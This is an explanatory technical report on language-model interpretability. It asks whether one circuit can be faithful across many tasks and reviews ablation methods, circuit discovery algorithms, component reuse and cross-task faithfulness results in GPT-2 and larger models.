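# Whether one circuit in a language model can perform well on every task

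## What a circuit is, and what one circuit for every task would mean

In research on language models, a circuit is a small part of a model's computation that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a neural network has learned. A language model has too many parts to study together, and most of them seem to matter little for a narrow behaviour, so researchers choose one behaviour and study the few parts that produce it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

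Most circuit research pairs one circuit with one task. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) recommended, among other things, that later research look into "ideal circuits that can perform well for every specific task". They gave the idea only that one line, which could mean two things. It could mean that each task has its own ideal circuit, which circuit researchers already assume, or that a single circuit can perform well on every task, which would be a surprising claim about how language models work.

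### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

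These components do not simply pass their results up to the next layer. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes as its input the total so far. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer of this process as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP block

The input to any component is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can draw the model as a computation graph. The nodes are the components, and the edges carry each component's output to every later component.

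*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because each attention head has three separate inputs, each with its own edges. Two of the inputs determine which positions the head attends to, and the third determines what it copies from them. Of the total, 31,320 edges go into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

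A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. One can write it as a mask, a list with a one for every edge the circuit keeps and a zero for every edge it drops. Some studies instead keep or drop whole components or single neurons, and Ge and colleagues worked with individual weights. This choice of unit, called the granularity, affects how hard a test the circuit faces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, which is a weaker test than keeping only the edges the search selected. Granularity also affects what a circuit's size means, so one can't compare the size of a circuit with 5% of the components to that of a circuit with 5% of the edges.

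### A task, and a way to switch off the rest

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known task in this literature, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right next word is "Mary". A task here is a dataset of such prompts with their answers and a measure of success. For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

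Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To check such an account, researchers must run the circuit without the rest of the model. Later components still need a value for each input, so researchers replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit, which they call ablation. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary. A later component may depend on an input's usual average, so zeroing that input can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced outputs with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

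Another option is to run the model on an altered prompt and copy the values from that run. Tigges and colleagues changed the giver, so the prompt ended "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer became "John". Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, so the prompt supported "Mary" and "John" about equally.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives. The usual formula, here as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, state it, is:

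faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the measure of success, m(full) is the intact model's score, m(empty) is the score when everything is ablated, and m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Suppose the intact model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3. When every edge carries values from a prompt whose answer is "John", the model favours "John" by 3, so m(empty) is −3. If the circuit alone favours "Mary" by 2.4, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.9.

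Suppose the altered prompts had used a third name, so that m(empty) was about 0. A circuit that scored the same 2.4 would then have a faithfulness of 0.8. In practice m(C) would change too, because the activations outside the circuit would be different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in ablation, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

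The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats a score above 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks edges that hurt performance on the task.

Another, coarser problem is that the score is an average over a dataset. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, warns that a circuit may match the model well on average but badly on a particular prompt.

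### How researchers find circuits

With 32,491 edges there are 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, so nobody can try them all. The most direct method is to test edges one by one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it ablates one incoming edge at a time and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. If ablating the edge increases that difference by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task where the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges. The method takes a lot of compute because it has to run the model separately for every edge.

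Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. It takes the difference between an edge's value on the original prompt and on the altered one, and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as the edge's value changes. This needs two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. But the gradient only measures the effect of very small changes, so the estimate can be close to zero even for an important edge, if the error barely changes near the point where the gradient is taken. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps (they used five) from the altered prompt to the original. The researcher then adds high-scoring edges until the circuit is faithful enough. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

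*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, which learns the mask directly. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that blends the edge's original value with its altered one. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty drives most of them to zero. A cut-off then turns each number into a zero or a one. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, the method found circuits that used 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model at evaluating Boolean expressions.

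These methods are all approximate searches. ACDC makes a series of greedy decisions, and in one case their order changed the result. EAP scores each edge as if the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning can end with a good mask that isn't the best one. So if a method finds no small circuit that performs well on ten tasks, one may still exist.

### Sufficiency, necessity and overlap

A faithful circuit is sufficient, meaning that it keeps the behaviour when everything else in the model is ablated. A circuit is necessary if ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines necessity this way and notes that a circuit containing every relevant part would be both sufficient and necessary.

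Many circuits are sufficient for a task but not necessary, because models have redundant components. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model contains two identical circuits and succeeds if either one works, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. They found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

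A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. For example, an ablation that ruins IOI may also ruin everything else the model can do. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures specificity as the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task, minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

Researchers mostly compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. Overlap here means the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them, also called the Jaccard index. Random circuits share some edges too, so a measured overlap should be reported with the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a random 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 1,625, then about 5% of the first circuit's edges, or 81, will also be in the second. Together the circuits contain 1,625 + 1,625 − 81 = 3,169 edges, so their overlap is 81 / 3,169,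 or about 2.6%. For two random circuits that each keep a fraction p of the edges, the expected overlap is p / (2 − p), which rises with circuit size and reaches a third when each circuit keeps half of the edges.

Ge and colleagues instead report the shared part as a percentage of one circuit. On that scale, two random circuits that each contain 5% of the model's edges would overlap by 5% on average. The two scales are easy to confuse, but if two equally large circuits share half their edges, their overlap is 50% on this scale and only about 33% on the Jaccard scale. Random edges are also an easy standard to beat, because circuits found by a search must connect the input to the output, and that alone may push them towards the same busy components.

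Two circuits can overlap heavily and still behave differently. A circuit can share 99% of its edges with a faithful one and fail because it lacks the edge that carries the answer. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from EAP and from EAP-IG both closely resembled reference circuits but differed in faithfulness, and they concluded that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Finding out whether the IOI circuit can perform another task therefore requires running it on that task.

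### The question stated exactly

The wording of Ge and colleagues could mean either that every task has a good circuit, possibly a different one for each, or that a single circuit is good for every task. Circuit researchers assume the first claim whenever they set out to find a circuit for a new task. This report is about the second, which is trivially true as stated, because the full model is a subgraph of itself and its faithfulness is 1 on every task by definition.

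The claim that one circuit performs well on every task is meaningful only with a size limit k, a tolerance e and a set of tasks T. A universal circuit for T is a single subgraph of size at most k whose faithfulness is at least 1 − e on each task in T. In GPT-2 small, for example, k could be 5% of the edges, e could be 0.2, and T could contain IOI and nine other tasks. The usual assumption is that each of the ten tasks has its own circuit of that size, whereas the universal claim is that the same 1,600 or so edges would be faithful enough on all ten.

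A universal circuit must score well on each task, so a circuit that scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on IOI is not universal, even though its average is 0.9. The definition also allows scores well above 1. If the circuit is meant to behave like the model, mistakes included, its score should have to stay within e of 1 on both sides. *Slaying the Hydra* describes one existing summary measure that rewards a circuit for scoring above the full model and another that penalises it.

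The choice of T matters at least as much as the two numbers. No finite list contains every task, so a result always concerns the tasks that somebody chose. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and a circuit that performs well on ten of those might fail on a more ordinary one. The full model must also be able to do the tasks. If it cannot tell "Mary" from "John", then m(full) is close to m(empty), the formula divides by nearly zero, and even a perfectly faithful circuit would do the task badly. Adding a task to T can never make the smallest universal circuit smaller, but only an experiment can show how fast the circuit grows as tasks are added.

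The definition also depends on the ablation. When the replacement values come from an altered prompt, the parts outside the circuit still carry the information the two prompts share, so the circuit has to supply only the difference. In IOI, the shared information is that the sentence mentions people and that one of them is giving something to somebody. With ten tasks and ten sets of altered prompts, the parts outside the circuit would carry information suited to each task, which would help a universal circuit a good deal. Zero ablation removes that help. Chen and colleagues note that circuits found with values from altered prompts typically fail when zeros replace those values. A universal circuit that still performed well under zero ablation would therefore be much stronger evidence of a general mechanism.

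Ge and colleagues' phrase "ideal circuit" has no settled meaning. Earlier in the same paper, they use it for a circuit that stores all the knowledge needed for a single task, and they guess that it would hold between 5% and 50% of the weights. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, an ideal circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal for one behaviour. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes an "ideal minimal circuit" as one that has the most informative components for a task and no irrelevant or redundant ones. None of these definitions requires one circuit to serve many tasks, so this report uses "universal circuit", as defined above, from here on.

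### Reusable parts, shared cores and universal circuits

Evidence for a universal circuit is easy to confuse with evidence for two other things. The first is a part that several tasks share. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a mechanism that was first found in a model writing sentences of a set length and that also counts down in many other tasks. Counting down is not enough to write a sentence or to perform any of the other tasks. The second is a mechanism that different models share. The paper also calls its mechanism universal in this sense, because another model represents length and position in the same way. Whether models share a mechanism is a separate question from whether one circuit serves many tasks in one model.

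A shared core is the set of parts that the circuits of several tasks have in common. The relevant claim is that every task needs this core, so ablating it damages performance on all of them. That doesn't establish what the core does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) distinguishes between tasks sharing an algorithm and tasks sharing components that the model simply needs for everything. In the second case, the core could be necessary for every task without determining how the model does any particular one.

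A universal circuit must be sufficient for every task in T, but it can exist without a shared core. Suppose ten tasks have ten circuits that share no edges, each containing 0.5% of the model's edges, and the circuits do not interfere with one another when they run together. Their union contains 5% of the model's edges and meets the definition at k = 5%. Conversely, ten tasks might all depend on the same 1% of the edges, but each might also need so many others that no circuit with less than half of the model's edges would be sufficient for all ten.

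## Parts of a model that several tasks reuse

If tasks shared no parts of the model, each task added to T would add a whole new circuit to the universal circuit, which would soon be as large as the model. Reuse would slow that growth. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looks for reuse by comparing the IOI circuit with the circuit for a task that seems quite different.

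### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Each prompt in the other task, Colored Objects, lists three things on a table, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and the model has to give the colour of one of them. The prompt starts with a solved example, which is enough to make the model answer with a colour. GPT-2 small did badly at this, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on all of their IOI prompts, but it gave the right colour on only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts. When it was wrong, it always gave the colour of another object on the table.

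The researchers found both circuits by path patching. This method replaces a head's output with the output it gives on an altered prompt, and lets the change reach only certain later parts of the model. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer, then looked for the heads that affect those, and worked back towards the input.

For IOI, they found the same steps in GPT-2 Medium that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. The heads that detect the repeated name include induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Inhibition heads then steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. GPT-2 Medium also has a negative mover head, which attends to that name and lowers its logit.

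The Colored Objects circuit begins and ends in the same way. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question repeats the one in the list, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In the middle, three content gatherer heads replace the inhibition heads. They carry information about the object named in the question to the last position, which steers the mover heads towards the right colour. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

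The two circuits contain 32 different heads, of which 25 (78%) belong to both. Only the IOI circuit includes its three inhibition heads and its negative mover, and only the Colored Objects circuit includes its three content gatherers, so the circuits have 29 and 28 heads respectively. Two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 4%.

The three inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one, so they don't help. Merullo and colleagues forced them and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%. With the inhibition heads corrected, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as they do to the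 repeated name in IOI.

This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works the same way on both kinds of prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the IOI circuit can do the Colored Objects task. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could point the heads at them, so they supplied most of the answer. They also left the rest of the model running, including every MLP block, so the experiment did not test whether the circuit is sufficient on its own.

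The 78% figure is not typical. The researchers picked Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to IOI's, and two other tasks gave much lower numbers. One was Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years with a later year. Its circuit has 18 components, many of them MLP blocks, and shares four with Colored Objects and three with IOI. The three it shares with IOI are all induction heads, which seem to be among the most widely reused parts of language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that heads that do this kind of copying are overrepresented among those the model uses for both common and rare inputs.

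The other task was to complete sentences such as "The capital of France is". Its circuit has 16 components, and the four it shares with both IOI and Colored Objects are all mover heads. Merullo and colleagues report these overlaps as 17% to 25% of the new task's circuit, a measure that gives higher percentages than the one used for the 78% figure. On the Jaccard scale, Greater-Than and Colored Objects overlap by only about 10%. The researchers warn against reading much into any exact number, because the field has no well-defined rule for which components belong to a circuit.

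The researchers also did a preliminary check on larger models, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. In GPT-2 Large, IOI and Colored Objects shared five of the ten. In GPT-2 XL they shared none, though five of the ten IOI heads played the same role on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths to the same result, which makes two tasks less likely to use the same heads. That would make a small universal circuit less likely. A circuit is a fixed list of parts, so if two tasks use the same method in different heads, a circuit for both must include both sets of heads, just as it would if the tasks had nothing in common.

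### Sequences and sums

Tasks that are closer in meaning might share more parts of a model. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) compared circuits for continuing three kinds of sequence in GPT-2 small: numerals, number words and months. Four heads mattered for all three, and removing any one of them from the circuit lowered performance on each task by more than a quarter. One of these heads detects neighbouring members of a sequence, another carries that information to the last position, and a third attends to the most recent member. An MLP block is then mainly responsible for producing the next member, and removing it lowered performance by more than 90%.

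The same researchers found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. When they ablated the heads it uses to continue sequences, the model failed on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20% to 33% when they ablated random heads. Arithmetic in this model depends on some of the same heads as sequence continuation, though the ablation can't show that those heads are enough for either task.

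In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as eight and adds six to get 14, using the same base-10 addition that it uses for other concepts rather than a special kind for months. Because months repeat after twelve, a later step turns 14 into February. The addition mechanism serves many tasks, but a circuit for this question also needs that later step, which is of no use for ordinary sums.

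### A mechanism that counts down

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* gives the most varied list of uses for a single mechanism. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length exactly right for targets below 11 words.

To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number. They ran the model on the prompt for the longer sentence and stopped it where the shorter sentence would have reached its last word. They then replaced the activations at the token just after the number with those from the prompt for the shorter sentence. If the copied activations carried the length, the model should end the sentence early by writing "telescope".

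Copying had a strong effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that, so the model must read the length from this token at around layer 18. Three heads in that layer had large outputs based on it. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third at the end. Their combined output grows steadily and is largest just before the target length.

These heads use ordinary attention to compare the current position with the goal. A head attends to an earlier token when a query vector from the current position matches a key vector from that token. In the countdown heads, the key represents the goal length and the query represents the current position. The keys trace a curve as the goal changes, and the queries trace a similar curve as the position changes. In two of the three heads, the curves line up so that the match is closest when the position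 roughly equals the goal. The third head is slightly offset and responds earlier.

When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length but didn't state that length, the model ended a third string at about the same point. The researchers then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt that had shorter strings. This made the model end the third string at about the shorter length.

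To find other tasks that use the mechanism, the researchers built a probe, a vector used to measure how strongly a pattern is present in the model's activations. The probe was layer 18's average attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence, minus its average at all other positions. They ran it on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and 5,000 chat conversations, had another language model summarise the strongest matches, and picked out the ones they found interesting. The probe responded near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, table cells and tweets in news articles. It also responded while the model processed haikus.

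The evidence for these other tasks is weaker than the evidence for sentences and strings. The copying experiments changed the model's behaviour, which shows that the model uses the length stored at those tokens. But the experiments replaced all the activations there, so they don't show how much of the effect passes through the three heads. For tweets, haikus and tables, the only evidence is that the probe responded. The paper reports no ablation of the heads on those tasks, so the heads could be active there without affecting what the model writes. And because the researchers chose the examples by hand, the list can't be used to estimate what share of all tasks involve counting down.

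### Heads that copy a distracting word

Two studies from October 2026 examine shared heads more closely. One concerns contextual entrainment, a language model's tendency to repeat words from its prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" can make the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had searched for the heads responsible among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind of prompt, it trained a mask to find a small set of heads whose removal reduces the effect. It concluded that the heads were largely specific to the relation in the prompt, such as the one between a country and its capital.

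Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that conclusion on 19 relations in four families, such as relations between parts and wholes. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal most increased the right answer's logit margin over the distracting answer, then removed the same heads on prompts about the other relations. A relation's margin rose by 4.72 logits on average when they removed the heads found for that relation, by 3.16 when they removed heads found for another relation in the same family, and by 2.80 when the heads came from a different family. More than half of the effect therefore carried over to relations with an unrelated meaning, and similarity of meaning added a little more.

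The researchers also searched for a set of 80 heads using a mixture of all the relations. The table gives the average recovery for this set and several others. Recovery is the amount that removing the heads increased the margin, divided by the amount the distractor had reduced it. A score above 1 means that the increase was larger than the reduction.

| 80 heads removed | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 40 from the mixed search, 20 from the family, 20 from the relation | 1.550 |
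| From the mixed search | 1.464 |
| From a search on the relation itself | 1.404 |
| From the family, leaving out the mixed search's heads | 0.959 |
| Rarely found by searches on single relations | 0.082 |
| Random | −0.091 |

The single mixed set of heads thus worked slightly better on average than sets chosen for each relation. Zheng and Shi report that a set found for one relation shared an average of about 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They also found that 75 of the mixed set's 80 heads turned up in at least one search on a single relation. This is less convincing evidence, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of those 80.

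The 33 shared heads amount to a Jaccard overlap of only 26%, yet one set of heads works for all the relations. Low overlap between circuits is therefore poor evidence against a common circuit. The same pattern of a shared core also appears in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

But this common set is far from a universal circuit. Removing it hardly affected how well the model completed relations when there was no distractor. The right answer was among the model's top three predictions 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the intact model. On separate tests of how well the model uses examples in its prompt, removing the set reduced how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions from 66.9% to 61.0%. So these heads contribute to the same error across 19 relations, but the model mostly uses other parts to name capitals and colours. One could also count the 19 relations as 19 versions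 of a single behaviour, copying a distracting word.

### One head in several roles

In the other October study, *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) examined whether a shared head does the same thing in each task. They told five models whether a small graph had each of three arrows: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They kept these facts the same and changed only the question, asking either whether the path from A through B to C was complete or whether there was a direct arrow from A to C.

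The researchers shifted one head's output by a fixed amount and measured how later parts of the model responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, shifting one head affected a later head more than twice as strongly when the question was about the direct arrow as when it was about the path. The same shift clearly affected another head when the question was about the path, but had almost no effect on it when the question was about the direct arrow.

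In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then changed the task without changing the text. They computed the average difference between the activations for two simpler questions, one about Fact 1 (the arrow from A to B) and one about Fact 2 (the arrow from B to C). Adding this difference at an early layer made the models answer a question about Fact 1 as though it were about Fact 2, and subtracting it did the reverse. Both models switched answers on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers.

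After the edit, two later heads that had responded mainly to Fact 1 responded mainly to Fact 2. Their effects on the rest of the model also changed. The researchers measured how strongly four selected parts of the model influenced one another and compared the result with the pattern that the other question normally produces. The edit reduced the squared distance between the two patterns by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

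The evidence is less clear on how much the link between two particular heads depends on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted one head's response to changes in the other, using measurements taken either in the matching task state or averaged over both states. Matching the state reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the shift, so neither had much effect on the answer.

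These results remove one reason to doubt that a universal circuit could exist. The same heads can read different facts when the model is in a different state, so tasks with different computations don't always need different parts. A mask fixes only which parts the circuit keeps, and what those parts compute can still vary with the prompt. However, the circuit would also have to include whatever puts the model into the right state for each task. The researchers set the state by editing activations at every position from the question onwards, so their experiment doesn't show how many parts the circuit would need to set it. The tasks were also very similar, since each only required the model to read one or two facts from the same list of three.

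### How much room reuse saves

Counts from GPT-2 Medium give a rough idea of how many components reuse saves. Separate circuits for IOI and Colored Objects would have 57 heads in total, while a combined circuit has 32. Adding Greater-Than brings the combined circuit to 46 components, and adding the capitals task brings it to about 57, compared with 91 for four separate circuits. The four-task circuit contains about 14% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, but this is an underestimate because the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects leave out the MLP blocks that were still running.

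Reuse makes a universal circuit smaller, but a part that many tasks use may not be enough to perform any of them on its own. Mover heads help with indirect object identification (IOI), Colored Objects and capitals, but they copy whatever they attend to. Without the right earlier heads, they would often copy the wrong word.

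## Running one task's circuit on another task

To find out whether the IOI circuit can name the colour of a pencil, we have to run it on Colored Objects prompts, however many heads it shares with the Colored Objects circuit. Hanna and colleagues proposed comparing circuits this way in 2024 and called the result cross-task faithfulness.

### How the test works

To test whether task B's circuit can do task A, a researcher first runs the full model on an altered prompt from task A and saves the value that every edge carries. She then runs the model on the matching original prompt. During this second run, edges in B's circuit carry the values the model computes, while all other edges carry their saved values. Finally, she scores the output with A's measure of success. The test takes only the mask, the list of edges in the circuit, from task B, and all activations come from running the model on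 task A's prompts.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, define the score, in slightly different notation, as:

F(A, B) = average over A's prompt pairs of (m(B's circuit) − m(altered)) / (m(full) − m(altered))

This is the usual faithfulness formula with m(empty) replaced by m(altered), the intact model's score on the altered prompt. F(A, A) is therefore the ordinary faithfulness of A's own circuit. F(A, B) and F(B, A) are separate measurements and can differ greatly.

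In GPT-2 small, for example, the average logit difference on IOI is 3.80 on the original prompts and 0.03 on prompts altered with a third name. If the Greater-Than circuit produced a logit difference of 0.41 on IOI, it would recover (0.41 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.10 of the model's performance. This calculation divides one average by another, as Hanna and colleagues do, whereas Kisako and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt pair and average the ratios.

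The second method is more vulnerable to small denominators. Suppose that on one pair the intact model's two scores differ by 0.001, and B's circuit scores half a logit above the altered score. That pair gets a score of 500, which raises the average over 500 pairs by 1. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, deals with this by skipping pairs whose gap is below 0.05.

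Kisako and colleagues also report F(A, B) / F(A, A), which compares B's circuit with A's own. This is useful when A's own circuit is too small to be fully faithful, but the ratio can mislead when F(A, A) is far from 1. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for deciding which part of a sum to calculate first had a faithfulness of only 0.24 on its own task. The circuit for naming a word's category scored 0.26 on that task, so its normalised score is 1.08, although neither circuit recovers much of the model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for gendered pronouns scored 0.94 on subject-verb agreement, which is close to the full model's performance, but its normalised score is only 0.59 because the subject-verb agreement circuit scored 1.60 on its own task.

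Cross-task faithfulness measures whether B's circuit is sufficient for task A, whereas ablating that circuit and running task A on the rest of the model would measure whether it is necessary. Researchers can also apply the test to variants of a single task, as Rai and colleagues did.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues started with six tasks in GPT-2 small: IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, naming the country a capital belongs to, choosing a pronoun for a stereotyped profession, and hypernymy, which means naming the category a word belongs to (continuing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). To test whether overlap predicts transfer, they needed some circuits that transferred, so they added three closely related tasks. Two were Greater-Than rewritten as a price range and as a sequence of numbers, and the third was naming a country's capital. For each task, they used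 the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

The three Greater-Than circuits performed well on one another's tasks, and so did the two capitals circuits. Most other pairs had a cross-task faithfulness near zero. Edge overlap followed a similar pattern, at about 0.4 for the closely related pairs and often between 0.05 and 0.15 for the rest.

Overlap looked much higher when the researchers counted components, at about 0.25 or more for every pair. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports component overlap well above edge overlap for every pair of tasks. Different tasks seem to use many of the same components but connect them differently, so a count of shared heads can make two circuits look more interchangeable than they are.

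Circuits generally failed on other tasks, but the hypernymy circuit did better. It scored 0.61 on naming the country for a capital, though the circuit for that task scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. The hypernymy circuit was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on the pronoun task. Task similarity probably explains some of this, because hypernymy and the capitals tasks all require the model to look up a property of a word. But Hanna and colleagues point out that the hypernymy circuit was much larger than the others. The circuits for the three added tasks had only 200 to 300 edges each before pruning.

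A circuit can look general just because it is large. The full model is faithful on every task, so a circuit found for any one task must eventually perform well on all of them as more of the model is added to it. A large circuit that does well on several tasks might contain a general mechanism, or it might just contain a lot of the model. Telling these apart would require comparing it with other circuits of the same size, both random ones and ones found for other tasks.

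Overlap and transfer were strongly correlated across all the pairs (0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges), but overlap was a poor guide to transfer in the middle of the range. Hypernymy and the country task had a component overlap of 0.58 and transferred mainly in one direction, while the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had an overlap of 0.64 and transferred well in both. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't show whether transfer works in one direction or both. A directional measure, the share of one circuit's parts that the other contains, reflected the hypernymy circuit's wide reach but overestimated other similarities, such as the one between hypernymy and Greater-Than.

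One reason for the mismatch is that some edges matter more than others. For example, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial.

### Grammar, facts and reasoning in larger models

The same three researchers repeated the test on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They wanted to know whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar and word meaning, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, as some neuroscientists argue the human brain does.

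The five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, hypernymy, choosing between "never" and "ever", and giving the singular or plural of an invented noun such as "trult". The functional tasks were IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than, capitals, and remembering which object is in which box. The researchers used 500 examples per task and again looked for the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of performance. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's edges and the one for Colored Objects needed 3.00%.

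The median edge overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between the groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. These lower scores are some evidence for a division between formal and functional skills, which was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from neurons. The scores within each group matter more to whether a universal circuit exists, because a typical circuit recovered only about an eighth of the model's performance on another task of the same broad kind.

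Even the tasks with higher overlap transferred less well than one might expect. IOI, Colored Objects and the box task stood out from most other pairs with an average overlap of 0.27, but they stood out much less as a group in the transfer results.

The effect of size was also mixed. The hypernymy and Colored Objects circuits, both large, performed best on other tasks. The circuit for the box task was also large but did not perform as well. A bigger circuit is more likely to contain what another task needs, but performance also depends on which edges it contains.

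All the circuits shared a core that included every MLP block in the model. Almost all the edges in this core connected one MLP block to another, and these edges ran through the whole depth of the model. Since circuits containing the core still failed on most other tasks, the core alone is very unlikely to be enough for those tasks. Leaving the core out of the comparison reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

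High transfer scores also warrant some caution because a circuit for task B may do well on task A partly by leaving out components that hurt performance on A.

### Sums, spelling and sentences

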